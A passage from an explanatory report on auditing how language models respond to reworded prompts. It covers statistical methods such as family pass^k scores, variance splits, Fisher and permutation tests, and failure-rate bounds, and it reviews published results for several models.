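With $k = 4$, the second formula is the family score from the first section. The two server prompts together have a family pass^4 of 5% and a family pass@4 of 100%. With $k = 1$, the formula gives the chance that the model succeeds on every variant when it attempts each one once, here $0.85 \times 0.60 = 51\%$. Scores for different $k$ or different family sizes aren't comparable.

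Kelly and colleagues needed 3,264 calls per model. They computed confidence intervals by resampling whole families of prompts instead of single prompts, because prompts in the same family are too similar to count as independent evidence.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* takes a different approach and divides the accuracy on paraphrased tasks by the accuracy on the original ones, with a cap at 1:

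$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

The experimenters ran each task five times and had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of it. They then divided accuracy after rewording by accuracy before, capping the ratio at 1. The ratio makes models of different ability easier to compare, since a fall from 90% to 72% and a fall from 50% to 40% both give 0.8. It misses changes that cancel out. If rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. Because of the cap, chance can only lower the ratio for a model with no sensitivity to wording. If noise typically moves the ratio by 5% either way, such a model will average about 0.98.

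The same paper measures run-to-run variation with a separate score, the average over tasks of $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task that the agent always or never completes scores 1. The two server wordings would score 0.49 and 0.04. With only five runs, the score is too high on average, because a model that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of zero.

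### Splitting the variation into its sources

A low family score could come from hard questions, bad wordings, unlucky pairings of the two, or chance. An auditor who repeats every question in every wording several times can separate these sources. Take two invented questions with these chances of a right answer:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
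| Question 2 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 65% |

If every answer scores 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. It splits exactly into four parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}.$$

The question averages are 5 points above and below 65%, so the questions contribute $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The wordings contribute the same amount. Question 1 in Wording A has a 90% chance, whereas adding the two effects would give 75%. All four cells differ from the sum of the effects by 15 points, so the interaction contributes $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The remaining 0.2, the average of $p(1-p)$ over the cells, is run-to-run variation.

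Chance therefore accounts for 88% of the variance in single answers, the interaction for 10%, and the questions and wordings for about 1% each. Comparing average scores would show that Wording A is 10 points better, but not that switching from A to B lowers the score by 40 points on one question and raises it by 20 on the other.

With real data, the auditor estimates each part from the results. The variance among repeated runs of the same prompt gives the run-to-run part. The variance of the cell averages, after subtracting the effects of question and wording, gives the interaction plus the run-to-run noise that remains after averaging, which the auditor can calculate and remove. The question and wording parts need similar corrections. Separating the interaction from the noise requires at least two runs per cell. With only one, the apparent interaction in this example would be about ten times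 too large. A design with 100 questions, 10 wordings and 5 runs takes 5,000 calls.

Sadrieh calculated his figure of 54% for the interaction from two gaps. The first is the gap between the best and worst template's average score. The second is the gap between the best and worst template on each question, averaged over the questions. His interaction share is one minus the ratio of the first gap to the second, which is not a share of variance. In the invented example, the gaps are 10 and 30 points, so his measure would give 67%, although the interaction makes up only 10% of the total variance. Sadrieh could leave out run-to-run variation because he ran open-weight models with the random draws turned off. On a closed model, that variation would widen the per-question gaps and inflate the share.

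The split also helps with planning. Suppose an auditor wants a model's average score on a fixed set of $J$ questions over all plausible wordings, and tries $I$ wordings with $K$ runs each. If the wordings are a random sample, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{IJ} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{IJK}.$$

Adding wordings shrinks all three terms, while adding runs shrinks only the last. With the variances above, 100 questions and 500 calls, the standard error is 5.6 points for five runs of one wording and 3.1 points for one run of each of five wordings. New wordings are therefore the better use of calls for estimating an average. Repeated runs are useful when the auditor wants to know how much of the variation is chance.

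### Testing whether a gap between two wordings is real

The two wordings of the server question produced 17 and 12 correct answers in 20 runs each, a gap of 25 percentage points that may well be luck. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the wording made no difference. In that case, the 11 wrong answers would fall at random among the 40 runs, and a split at least as uneven as 3 and 8 would happen about 16% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. But the data are consistent with true gaps from roughly −2 to 52 points, so they don't show that the wording is harmless.

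The number of runs should come from a calculation made before the test. To detect a true difference between $p_1 = 0.85$ and $p_2 = 0.60$ with 80% probability at the 5% level, the standard formula gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 49$$

runs per wording, where $\bar p = 0.725$ is the average of the two rates. Fisher's test is somewhat more cautious than this formula assumes and needs about 57. With 20 runs per wording, an auditor would miss a true gap of 25 points more than half the time. Smaller gaps cost far more, and telling 85% from 75% takes about 250 runs per wording.

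If the 20 answers came from 20 different questions, each asked once in both wordings, the auditor should compare the wordings question by question. McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used to compare models on the same questions, counts only the questions where the two results differ. The totals of 17 and 12 could mean that five questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way (exact p = 0.06), or that eight went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right (p = 0.23). Because the totals don't distinguish these cases, a published audit should include the results for each question.

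Testing many wordings produces more false alarms. If an auditor compares ten harmless paraphrases with the original at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.5% here. To keep an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point gap, the auditor would then need about 84 runs per wording instead of 49.

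### Comparing answers that are not simply right or wrong

Real answers to the server question are paragraphs of advice, and an auditor may have no answer key. For such cases, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents distribution-based perturbation analysis, a test that compares the answers with each other and needs no reference answer.

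The auditor first samples $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the reworded one. An embedding model then converts each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ with vectors $e(y)$ and $e(y')$, the cosine similarity is

$$s(y, y') = \frac{e(y) \cdot e(y')}{\lVert e(y) \rVert\, \lVert e(y') \rVert},$$

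which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

Next, the auditor computes two collections of similarities. $P_0$ contains the similarities between all pairs of answers to the original prompt, and shows how much the answers vary by chance. $P_1$ contains the similarities between each original answer and each answer to the reworded prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, $P_0$ has 190 values and $P_1$ has 400. If the rewording has no effect, the two collections should have similar distributions.

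The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\omega = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P_1 \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_1).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}(P \Vert M)$ is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of $P$'s probability to $M$'s. Similarities are decimals that rarely repeat exactly, so the auditor has to sort them into bins first, and the choice of bins affects the result.

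A permutation test then gives the p-value. The program mixes all 40 answers together, deals them at random into two new groups of 20, and computes the effect size again. It repeats this $B$ times and counts how often a random split produces an effect at least as large as the real one:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{1 + B}.$$

The shuffling reuses the existing answers, so it requires no further calls to the model. Fisher's exact test uses the same logic for answers that are either right or wrong.

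The program shuffles answers. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method that shuffled the similarities instead. The similarities are correlated, because one odd answer affects every similarity that involves it, so the 190 values in $P_0$ are much weaker evidence than 190 independent measurements. The 2025 paper gives this correlation as the reason for the change. Auditors should check whether their software shuffles answers or similarities.

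The effect size means little without the p-value, because it can't be negative and chance alone makes it positive. Rauba and colleagues put "Act as" and a role in front of a medical question and compared the answers with those to the plain question. For GPT-4, the role of doctor gave an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant, while comedian gave a significant 0.32. None of the four medical roles changed GPT-4's answers significantly, but two of the four unrelated roles did. The p-value alone is also misleading, since with enough samples even a trivial change in style becomes significant.

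A significant result shows that the answers changed, not necessarily that they got worse. Rauba and colleagues therefore suggest testing both changes that should matter and changes that should not. In a test on advice about heart disease, they altered the patient's name, which should make no difference, and cholesterol or diabetes information, which should. A good model's answers change significantly in many cases when the medical information is altered, but in few when the name is. Phi-3 did best when the user would accept a false alarm rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

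#### Dependence on the embedding

These measurements depend on the embedding model. Rauba and colleagues assume that it always gives the same vector for the same text, and that it ranks pairs of answers by similarity as people would. In their checks, p-values and effect sizes changed with the choice of embedding, although the effects of the creative roles persisted across several. Measures based on shared words did worse, because small changes in phrasing affected them strongly.

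An embedding can miss a change in meaning or register a change that is only in format. "Turn on directory listing" and "turn off directory listing" share almost every word and may get very similar vectors, though the first is bad security advice. The same advice may get rather different vectors when it is written as a bulleted list and as a paragraph. When the test finds no shift, the auditor can conclude only that this embedding did not detect one.

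Some precautions take little effort. The auditor can choose the embedding before seeing the results, repeat the analysis with another, and compute all the vectors in one session, since an embedding model behind an API can change too. The auditor can also test the embedding on a few pairs of answers that a human expert has already judged equivalent or contradictory.

### Paraphrases that change the question

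Every method so far assumes that the wordings ask for the same thing. The two versions of the server question are a borderline case. "Which weak settings should we check for?" covers settings that could slow the server down or reveal its software version, while "Which weak settings would let an attacker in?" arguably doesn't. A model that leaves these settings out of its second answer may be responding to a difference in meaning that the auditor missed.

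Flawed items are common even in carefully written tests. Kelly and colleagues kept 251 families of prompts whose original questions people had shown to be easy enough. A quality check then removed 115 of them for ambiguity, wrong reference answers, trouble with the automatic grader, or variants that had changed the task. Sadrieh also screened his prompt templates by hand. One of them read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and the expected answer was "other location", a category label that did not appear in the prompt. Any model would fail with that template and look sensitive to wording.

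Embedding similarity is a weak filter for bad paraphrases. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied paraphrases of the instructions that tell a model how to grade answers. The paraphrases had an average embedding similarity of 0.93, but more similar pairs did not lead to more consistent grades. They also asked people whether each pair called for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for some real differences in meaning.

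A stronger check is to have people answer both versions. If their answers also differ, the change in the model's answer is not clear evidence of a flaw. Testing several models also helps. In one of Kelly's families, 15 of 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers, while the other three prompts together produced 11. The family had passed a manual check, so the variant may be harder. Whether or not it is, the failures are better evidence about that prompt than about any single model's sensitivity.

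FormatSpread avoids most of these doubts by changing only the layout, but layout changes matter less to ordinary users than changes in wording.

### Graders that react to wording

When answers are too varied for a simple program to grade, auditors often have another language model grade them, and that model can also be sensitive to wording. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its grading instructions and had it grade four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four models changed with 36% of the versions.

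Subasic and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording with five grading models and five wordings of each set of instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all grades match and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance. With identical instructions and a temperature near zero, kappa was 0.89. With reworded instructions, it averaged 0.40 in their detailed results, though their text also gives a figure of 0.24. Human graders given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Models were more consistent when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) than when they rated the general quality of a dialogue (0.26).

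Even with identical instructions, kappa fell to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Many current closed models don't let users lower the temperature, so an auditor who uses one as a grader may get noisy grades however carefully they word the instructions.

Keeping the grading instructions fixed helps somewhat, because a harsh grader is then harsh towards both sets of answers. But graders usually see the question as well as the answer. If a grader sees the original question with one set of answers and the reworded question with the other, a difference in scores may come from the grader's own sensitivity to wording rather than the tested model's. When both wordings should have the same answer, the auditor can always show the grader one standard version of the question and hide which prompt produced the answer.

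Random grading errors have the opposite effect and make real gaps look smaller. If a grader fails one in ten correct answers and passes one in ten wrong ones, true rates of 85% and 60% appear as 78% and 58%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 20, and detecting it takes about 85 runs per wording instead of 49.

Scores that require every answer to be right are especially vulnerable to harsh grading. Kelly and colleagues had a model from another company review the answers that their grader had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them, or 0.3% of all answers, as possibly correct. Because a family score depends on 16 answers, such errors would spoil nearly 5% of otherwise perfect families if they occurred independently. The review did not cover answers marked right, so it gives no estimate of how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

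Averaging grades across several versions of the grading instructions makes the grades more stable, but five versions require five times as many calls. Subasic and colleagues used the extra versions selectively, which reduced the calls to about twice the original number and kept 86% of the gain in consistency. An auditor can also grade a random sample of answers by hand, drawn equally from both wordings and from answers marked right and wrong. If the grader makes more mistakes with one wording than with the other, part of the measured gap comes from the grader.

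## How much wording matters for current closed models

Studies of older models, several of which Sadrieh reviews, found very large effects of wording. Sclar and colleagues measured accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent formats. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst phrasing for Llama-2-70B-chat, an open-weight model from 2023. Recent studies mostly find much smaller effects on average scores. But current closed models can still answer one version of an easy question correctly every time and fail a near-copy of it. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to weaknesses in the models and how much to the tests.

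### Right once and right every time

The 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested on their families of four prompts are all closed and come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had six tries at every prompt, with no system prompt, no tools and the provider's default sampling settings. These are the results for six of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | Whole family right (16 answers) |
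|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by about 4 points in ordinary accuracy and 19 points in the family score.

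The gap between the two middle columns shows how much a model's success depends on chance. For GPT-6.2 Astra the columns are almost equal, so it fails the same dozen or so prompts nearly every time and gets nearly all the others right every time. For GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, they differ by more than 24 points. On average over the 18 models, constant and occasional failures contribute about equally to the shortfall in the family score, but in the best model the occasional ones have mostly disappeared. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would therefore help users of GPT-6 Luna much more than users of GPT-6.2 Astra.

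Reasoning effort also matters for some models. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score falls from 92.4% to 74.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changes. The loss can be much larger on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the effort of another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on questions about images.

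A few failures are refusals caused by the provider's safety checks, and these occurred only with Anthropic's models. For Claude Opus 5.5, refusals occurred on 1.6% of runs, and counting them as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### Failing one version and passing the other three

For each of the 12 best models, in between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure, the model had trouble with exactly one of the four prompts and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. This suggests that most failures don't come from a missing skill, which would tend to make a model fail all four.

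This figure is less surprising than it looks, because rare failures seldom fall in the same family. If 8% of a model's prompts had at least one wrong answer, and these prompts were spread at random among the families, 88% of the failing families would contain just one of them. Kelly and colleagues also compared the measured family scores with those expected if a model failed each prompt independently. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, against 77.4% under independence. Failures therefore cluster only weakly within families, and a model's success on one version of a question is poor evidence that it will succeed on another. An auditor who tests one randomly chosen version per family would detect a family with a single failing prompt only one time in four.

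Versions differ in more than wording. In 79 of the 136 families, the prompts include images, and a new image can be harder to read regardless of the wording. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. On the 57 text-only families, the nine best models had family scores between 83% and 97%, so for those models and questions, wording can account for a loss of at most 3 to 17 points. The effect is probably smaller, because some variants also change the correct answer and some failures happen by chance.

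### Why these are not everyday failure rates

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries. If each try fails 1% of the time on an ordinary question and 10% of the time on a tricky one, and the tries are independent, the 20 tries will produce at least one failure on 18% of the ordinary questions and 88% of the tricky ones. The test therefore contains a far larger share of tricky questions than everyday use does. To keep a question, reviewers also had to agree that failing it would look absurd to an ordinary person.

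This selection affects the tested models unequally. Sixteen of the 18 were released after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting prompts, so the screening did not target these models' particular mistakes. But they may share weaknesses with older models from the same companies.

Failure rates in everyday use could also be higher than in these tests, because real work often takes many steps and one mistake can spoil the whole task. A model with a family score below 100% may still be at least as reliable as a person. If people were 90.8% accurate on every prompt, as they were on the originals, and their mistakes were independent, they would answer all four prompts in a family correctly only about 68% of the time, with one attempt at each. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants, so nobody knows the real figure.

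### Agents given reworded tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested agents on longer tasks. The 15 closed models they tested were released between March 2024 and May 2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which now have successors. They used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files or code and have short final answers that must match a reference. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. In these tasks, an agent handles an airline's customers, and a program checks whether the booking database ends up in the right state.

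The five paraphrases of each task imitate a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, so the results reflect messy typing as well as rewording. Some paraphrases also changed the difficulty of the task. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

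Most models scored close to the maximum on tests of technical problems such as timeouts and renamed data fields. Their scores differed much more when the wording changed. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. The newest models handled rewording modestly better than older ones. Robustness on GAIA, a score that combines rewording with the two technical tests, was one of the few measures that improved noticeably over the two years.

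Small differences between models in this study may be due to chance. With 26 tasks and five runs in each condition, if an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task and rewording has no effect, its ratio of reworded to original accuracy would still typically vary by about 8% either way. On GAIA the same calculation gives about 3%, so the drops there are more credible.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference between the benchmarks. An airline agent can take only a limited number of actions, so a slight misreading rarely changes what it does by much. An agent on the open web may start a completely different search and build on the mistake at each later step. If so, a company that tests rewording only on narrow, well-structured tasks will overestimate how well its agent handles open-ended ones.

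### A medical example

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, examined rewording in five models, with 100 questions per condition from MedMCQA, a large collection of multiple-choice medical questions. Only one of the models, GPT-3.5, is closed, and it is several generations old. The others were Llama 3 and three models adapted to medicine: BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT.

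GPT-3.5 gave a valid response to 99.2% of the original questions, 96.1% after Alkaeed replaced medical terms with synonyms, and 94.2% after changes to sentence structure. The other four models fell to between 93% and 95% after the structural changes, so medical training gave no obvious protection.

These numbers don't establish Alkaeed's conclusion that minor changes of phrasing can produce harmful outputs. The paper describes a fall in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those figures match the rate of valid responses, and a valid response can still be medically wrong. The results table has no separate figure for accuracy. The samples are also small. If 1 of 100 answers failed before rewording and 6 of 100 failed after, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.12. Some of the synonyms are also doubtful, such as replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope",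 the instrument.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found that paraphrasing had no reliable effect in four models. Their prompts describe small emergencies. In one, rain begins to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to move first. A Gemini model paraphrased each of 285 prompts once, and two other models checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. The researchers kept the 262 paraphrases that passed and ran each one four times.

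DeepSeek V4 Pro put the person or animal first in 14.7% of its answers to the original prompts and 11.7% of its answers to the paraphrases. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −6.3 to +0.3 points. For GLM 5.3 Flash, the share rose from 17.4% to 19.5%, with an interval from −4.8 to +9.1. Both intervals include zero, so any effect of paraphrasing was too small to detect. When Li and colleagues instead changed the facts in ten prompts so that the person or animal was in real danger, DeepSeek V4 Pro put them first every time and GLM 5.3 Flash did so 95% of the time.

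This is good evidence against large average effects from careful paraphrases, but it does not rule out moderate ones. The interval for GLM 5.3 Flash includes a rise of nine points. Testing one paraphrase per prompt also can't reveal the worst wording. Because Li and colleagues reused answers they had collected earlier for the original prompts, a model update between the two rounds could have created or hidden a difference.

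Their data also show how easily a tester could mistake chance variation for sensitivity to wording. At its lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro made conflicting choices on 35% of the prompts when given exactly the same wording four times. A tester who asked each version only once would see many changed answers and might attribute them to the paraphrasing.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about pathology images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. If 20% of answers change and accuracy stays the same, as many as one in ten may have gone from right to wrong, and as many from wrong to right. A hospital would care about the answers that became wrong, which the average score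 doesn't show.

*SecJev* (2026) gives smaller figures for a specialised security model in four sizes. On 1,400 pairs of original and paraphrased questions, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and 95% to 98% of the answers stayed the same. The net loss was between one and 13 correct answers, depending on the size of the model, but between 15 and 38 right answers became wrong. Accuracy fell more on some tasks, with the smallest model dropping from 91% to 85% on one and from 39% to 32% on another.

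Neither result comes from the leading closed models, and some of the changed answers may be due to run-to-run variation. Still, the results suggest that researchers who find no effect and those who find a worrying one may be describing the same behaviour, because paraphrasing can leave the average almost unchanged and still alter the answer a particular user gets.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

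*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies to rigid scoring. A scoring program that looks for an exact string or a fixed position may reject a correct answer because of its format, which can easily change with the prompt. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with either of two wordings. If the program misses 5% of the correct answers with one wording and 25% with the other, the scores will be 85.5% and 67.5%, and the tester will report an 18-point effect of wording that comes entirely from the scoring.

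Alkaeed's paper gives an example. The prompt required the diagnosis to appear under the label "answer". After a change of vocabulary, the model still gave the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but labelled it "My answer is". A doctor would hardly notice the difference, but hospital software that looks for the label "answer" would miss the diagnosis. Whether the failure is an artefact therefore depends on who or what receives the answer, so an auditor should report correctness and format separately.

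Rigid scoring may also explain part of the effect of rewording on agents. GAIA requires a match with a reference answer, with some allowance for formatting, while τ-bench checks only the final state of a database. Rewording did more harm on GAIA, as one would expect if scoring were partly responsible. But Rabanser and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to go wrong, and this would produce the same pattern. Regrading the saved GAIA answers with a more tolerant method would help distinguish the two explanations.

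Rigid scoring could explain only a small part of the 26 points that Claude Fable 5.2 loses on the family score. Kelly and colleagues used a model as the grader, with rules for accepting equivalent forms of an answer, and when they checked the answers marked wrong, they found few that might deserve credit.

Sensitivity also appears in tasks that have no reference answer. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, half of them closed, to describe an alien creature. Three other models counted how many of ten biological features differed from those of Earth animals. These graders agreed closely, but the scores still depended on the wording of the prompt, so the benchmark averages over six prompts. The scoring may also contribute to this sensitivity, because longer descriptions mention more features and so tend to score higher. A prompt that invites more detail can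 therefore raise the score without making the ideas any stranger.

When a model does the grading instead of a rigid program, the result also depends on the grader's own sensitivity to wording, and no known way of writing the instructions prevents this. Subasic and colleagues classified 50 sets of grading instructions by six features of their wording and found that none of the features consistently made different models agree more. Demanding a strict output format seemed to help at first, but the benefit almost vanished in a group of prompts written to vary that feature.

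On balance, the objection is a strong reason to distrust the largest gaps in the older literature, especially where a program graded answers by comparing strings. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the failures that Kelly and colleagues found. The most convincing evidence of real sensitivity would come from running pure paraphrases repeatedly on current closed models, grading the answers tolerantly, and reporting results for each question. None of these studies does all of this.

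### Brittle models or memorised questions

Even a perfectly graded drop has another possible cause. Benchmark questions often circulate on the web, so a model may have seen the originals, with their answers, during training. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a certain kind of problem by working them out. If it has also memorised the answers to 30% of the questions in a benchmark, it will score

$$0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times 0.80 = 86\%.$$

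Suppose a model scores 86% on a benchmark partly because it recognises some of the questions, and its score falls to 80% when rewording prevents this. The lower score is the better measure of its ability. A customer with a new problem would not see a six-point penalty for rewording, because the model would not recognise the problem in any wording. However, a model that is sensitive to wording could produce the same two scores. Its customers should worry, because an unusual phrasing of a new problem might also cause a failure.

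A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording than on almost any paraphrase, while a model that is only brittle should do better on some paraphrases than on the original and worse on others. Better performance on the original still does not prove memorisation, because the person who wrote the question may have written it more clearly than the model that paraphrased it.

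*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) brought this problem to wide attention by generating new versions of school mathematics problems from templates, to test whether models could generalise or had memorised particular phrasings. The models it tested are now old, but newer work has the same ambiguity. GAIA and MedMCQA are both public, so memorised answers could have raised the scores on the original questions in either study. An agent with a web browser could also find the answer to a GAIA question by searching for its text. Rabanser and colleagues mention such shortcuts as a reason to generate new test questions.

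Memorisation of the original questions is a poor explanation for the failures that Kelly and colleagues found. They wrote the questions from scratch, and the 12 best models did about equally well on originals and variants. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered correctly all four times on 95.6% of the originals and 93.2% of the variants. In families with failures, the original was the most-failed prompt about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance with four prompts. Any small advantage for the originals may come partly from selection, because Kelly and colleagues often dropped the easiest variant to reduce a family to four prompts.

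Memory can also cause failures on new questions. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that had changed and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. For instance, it might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the question's author changed the condition that answer depends on. Such answers make up less than 1% of all answers in the test, and the 8% is approximate because another model classified the errors. The failure matters more than its frequency suggests, since a user whose problem closely resembles a well-known one has no reason to expect trouble.

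A model with this habit can pass every test of harmless paraphrases, so auditors also need edits that should change the answer.

The most direct way to find out which originals a model has seen is to search its training data, but providers of closed models do not give outsiders access to it. Auditors can instead look for indirect signs of memorisation in the model's outputs, or write new questions and keep them secret. Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of their 544 prompts for this reason. However, testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its provider, so even a private test stays secret only if the provider keeps the questions out of later training.

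## What a limited number of queries can prove

Even with fresh questions and a perfect grader, an auditor can test only a tiny share of what users might type. How much the results prove depends on the claim. An auditor might, for example, want to know whether a closed model gives dangerous security advice, such as telling a customer to turn on directory listing.

The easiest claim to support is an average over a stated set of inputs. If the auditor asks 500 listed questions and 490 of the answers are safe, the model scored 98% on that list, and repeated runs show how much the score varies by chance. A bound on rare failures, such as "at most 1% of the questions customers send to a particular help desk get dangerous advice", also covers questions the auditor never asked. Queries can support such a bound if the auditor draws the questions at random from the help desk's traffic.

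Queries can't prove that the model never gives dangerous advice in response to any prompt, though a single dangerous answer disproves it. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, put the number of possible prompts at about $10^{10000}$ for a model that reads 2,000 tokens, and any untested prompt could be an exception. Even a prompt that has passed a thousand times may fail on the next run.

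### No failures in 300 queries

If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent queries is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor finds the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 queries this gives 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor reasonably believed before the test.

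Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many queries. To get the bound below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 queries without a failure. A service that answers a million such questions a day could meet that bound and still give dangerous advice 100 times a day.

One failure in the 300 queries raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. To allow for one failure and still claim a 1% bound, an auditor needs about 473 queries. The auditor has to choose that number in advance, because adding queries until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

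The queries must also be independent. Suppose the model always fails on 5% of questions and never on the rest. An auditor who asks 30 questions ten times each has a 21% chance of seeing no failures, despite making 300 calls. With 300 different questions, the chance is less than one in a million. Repeating the same questions therefore doesn't tighten a bound on the failure rate across questions.

Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the grader detects only 80% of dangerous answers, 300 answers with none flagged support a bound of about 1.25%.

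### When users or the system change

The bound applies to questions drawn from the same source as the test questions, and real users may write differently. Suppose a model fails on 10% of hurried, misspelled questions and 0.1% of tidy ones. If 2% of the test questions are hurried, the failure rate on the test source is about 0.3%, and 300 queries will produce no failures about 41% of the time. The auditor then reports a failure rate below 1%, which is correct for the test source. But if 40% of real users' questions are hurried, the failure rate in use is about 4%.

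An auditor who knows roughly how the two sources differ can correct for this. If no kind of question is more than $r$ times as common in real use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most $r$ times the rate on the test source. In the example, hurried questions are 20 times as common in real use, so the 1% bound becomes 20%, which is valid but not very useful. Sampling from real traffic is much better, but outsiders rarely have access to it. The correction also fails against attackers, who may send prompts that the test source would never produce.

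A change in the system has a similar effect. If the provider updates the model after the first 150 of 300 queries, only the last 150 apply to the new version, and they bound its failure rate at 2%. The auditor may not know about the update. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. The old results may still be a reasonable guide to a slightly updated model, but that is a judgement about the update that the statistics don't support.

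### Certifying sets of related prompts

LLMCert-B, a method by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, applies this kind of bound to sets of related prompts. It tests for counterfactual bias, where a model's answers differ in substance when only the demographic group in the prompt changes. The tester takes a set of prompts that differ only in the group and adds the same randomly drawn prefix to each. A bias detector then classifies the model's answers, taken together, as biased or unbiased. Each set counts as one success or one failure, however many prompts it contains.

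From $k$ unbiased sets out of $n$, the program computes a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. For 95% confidence, its ends $p_l$ and $p_u$ satisfy

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_l) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_u) = 0.025,$$

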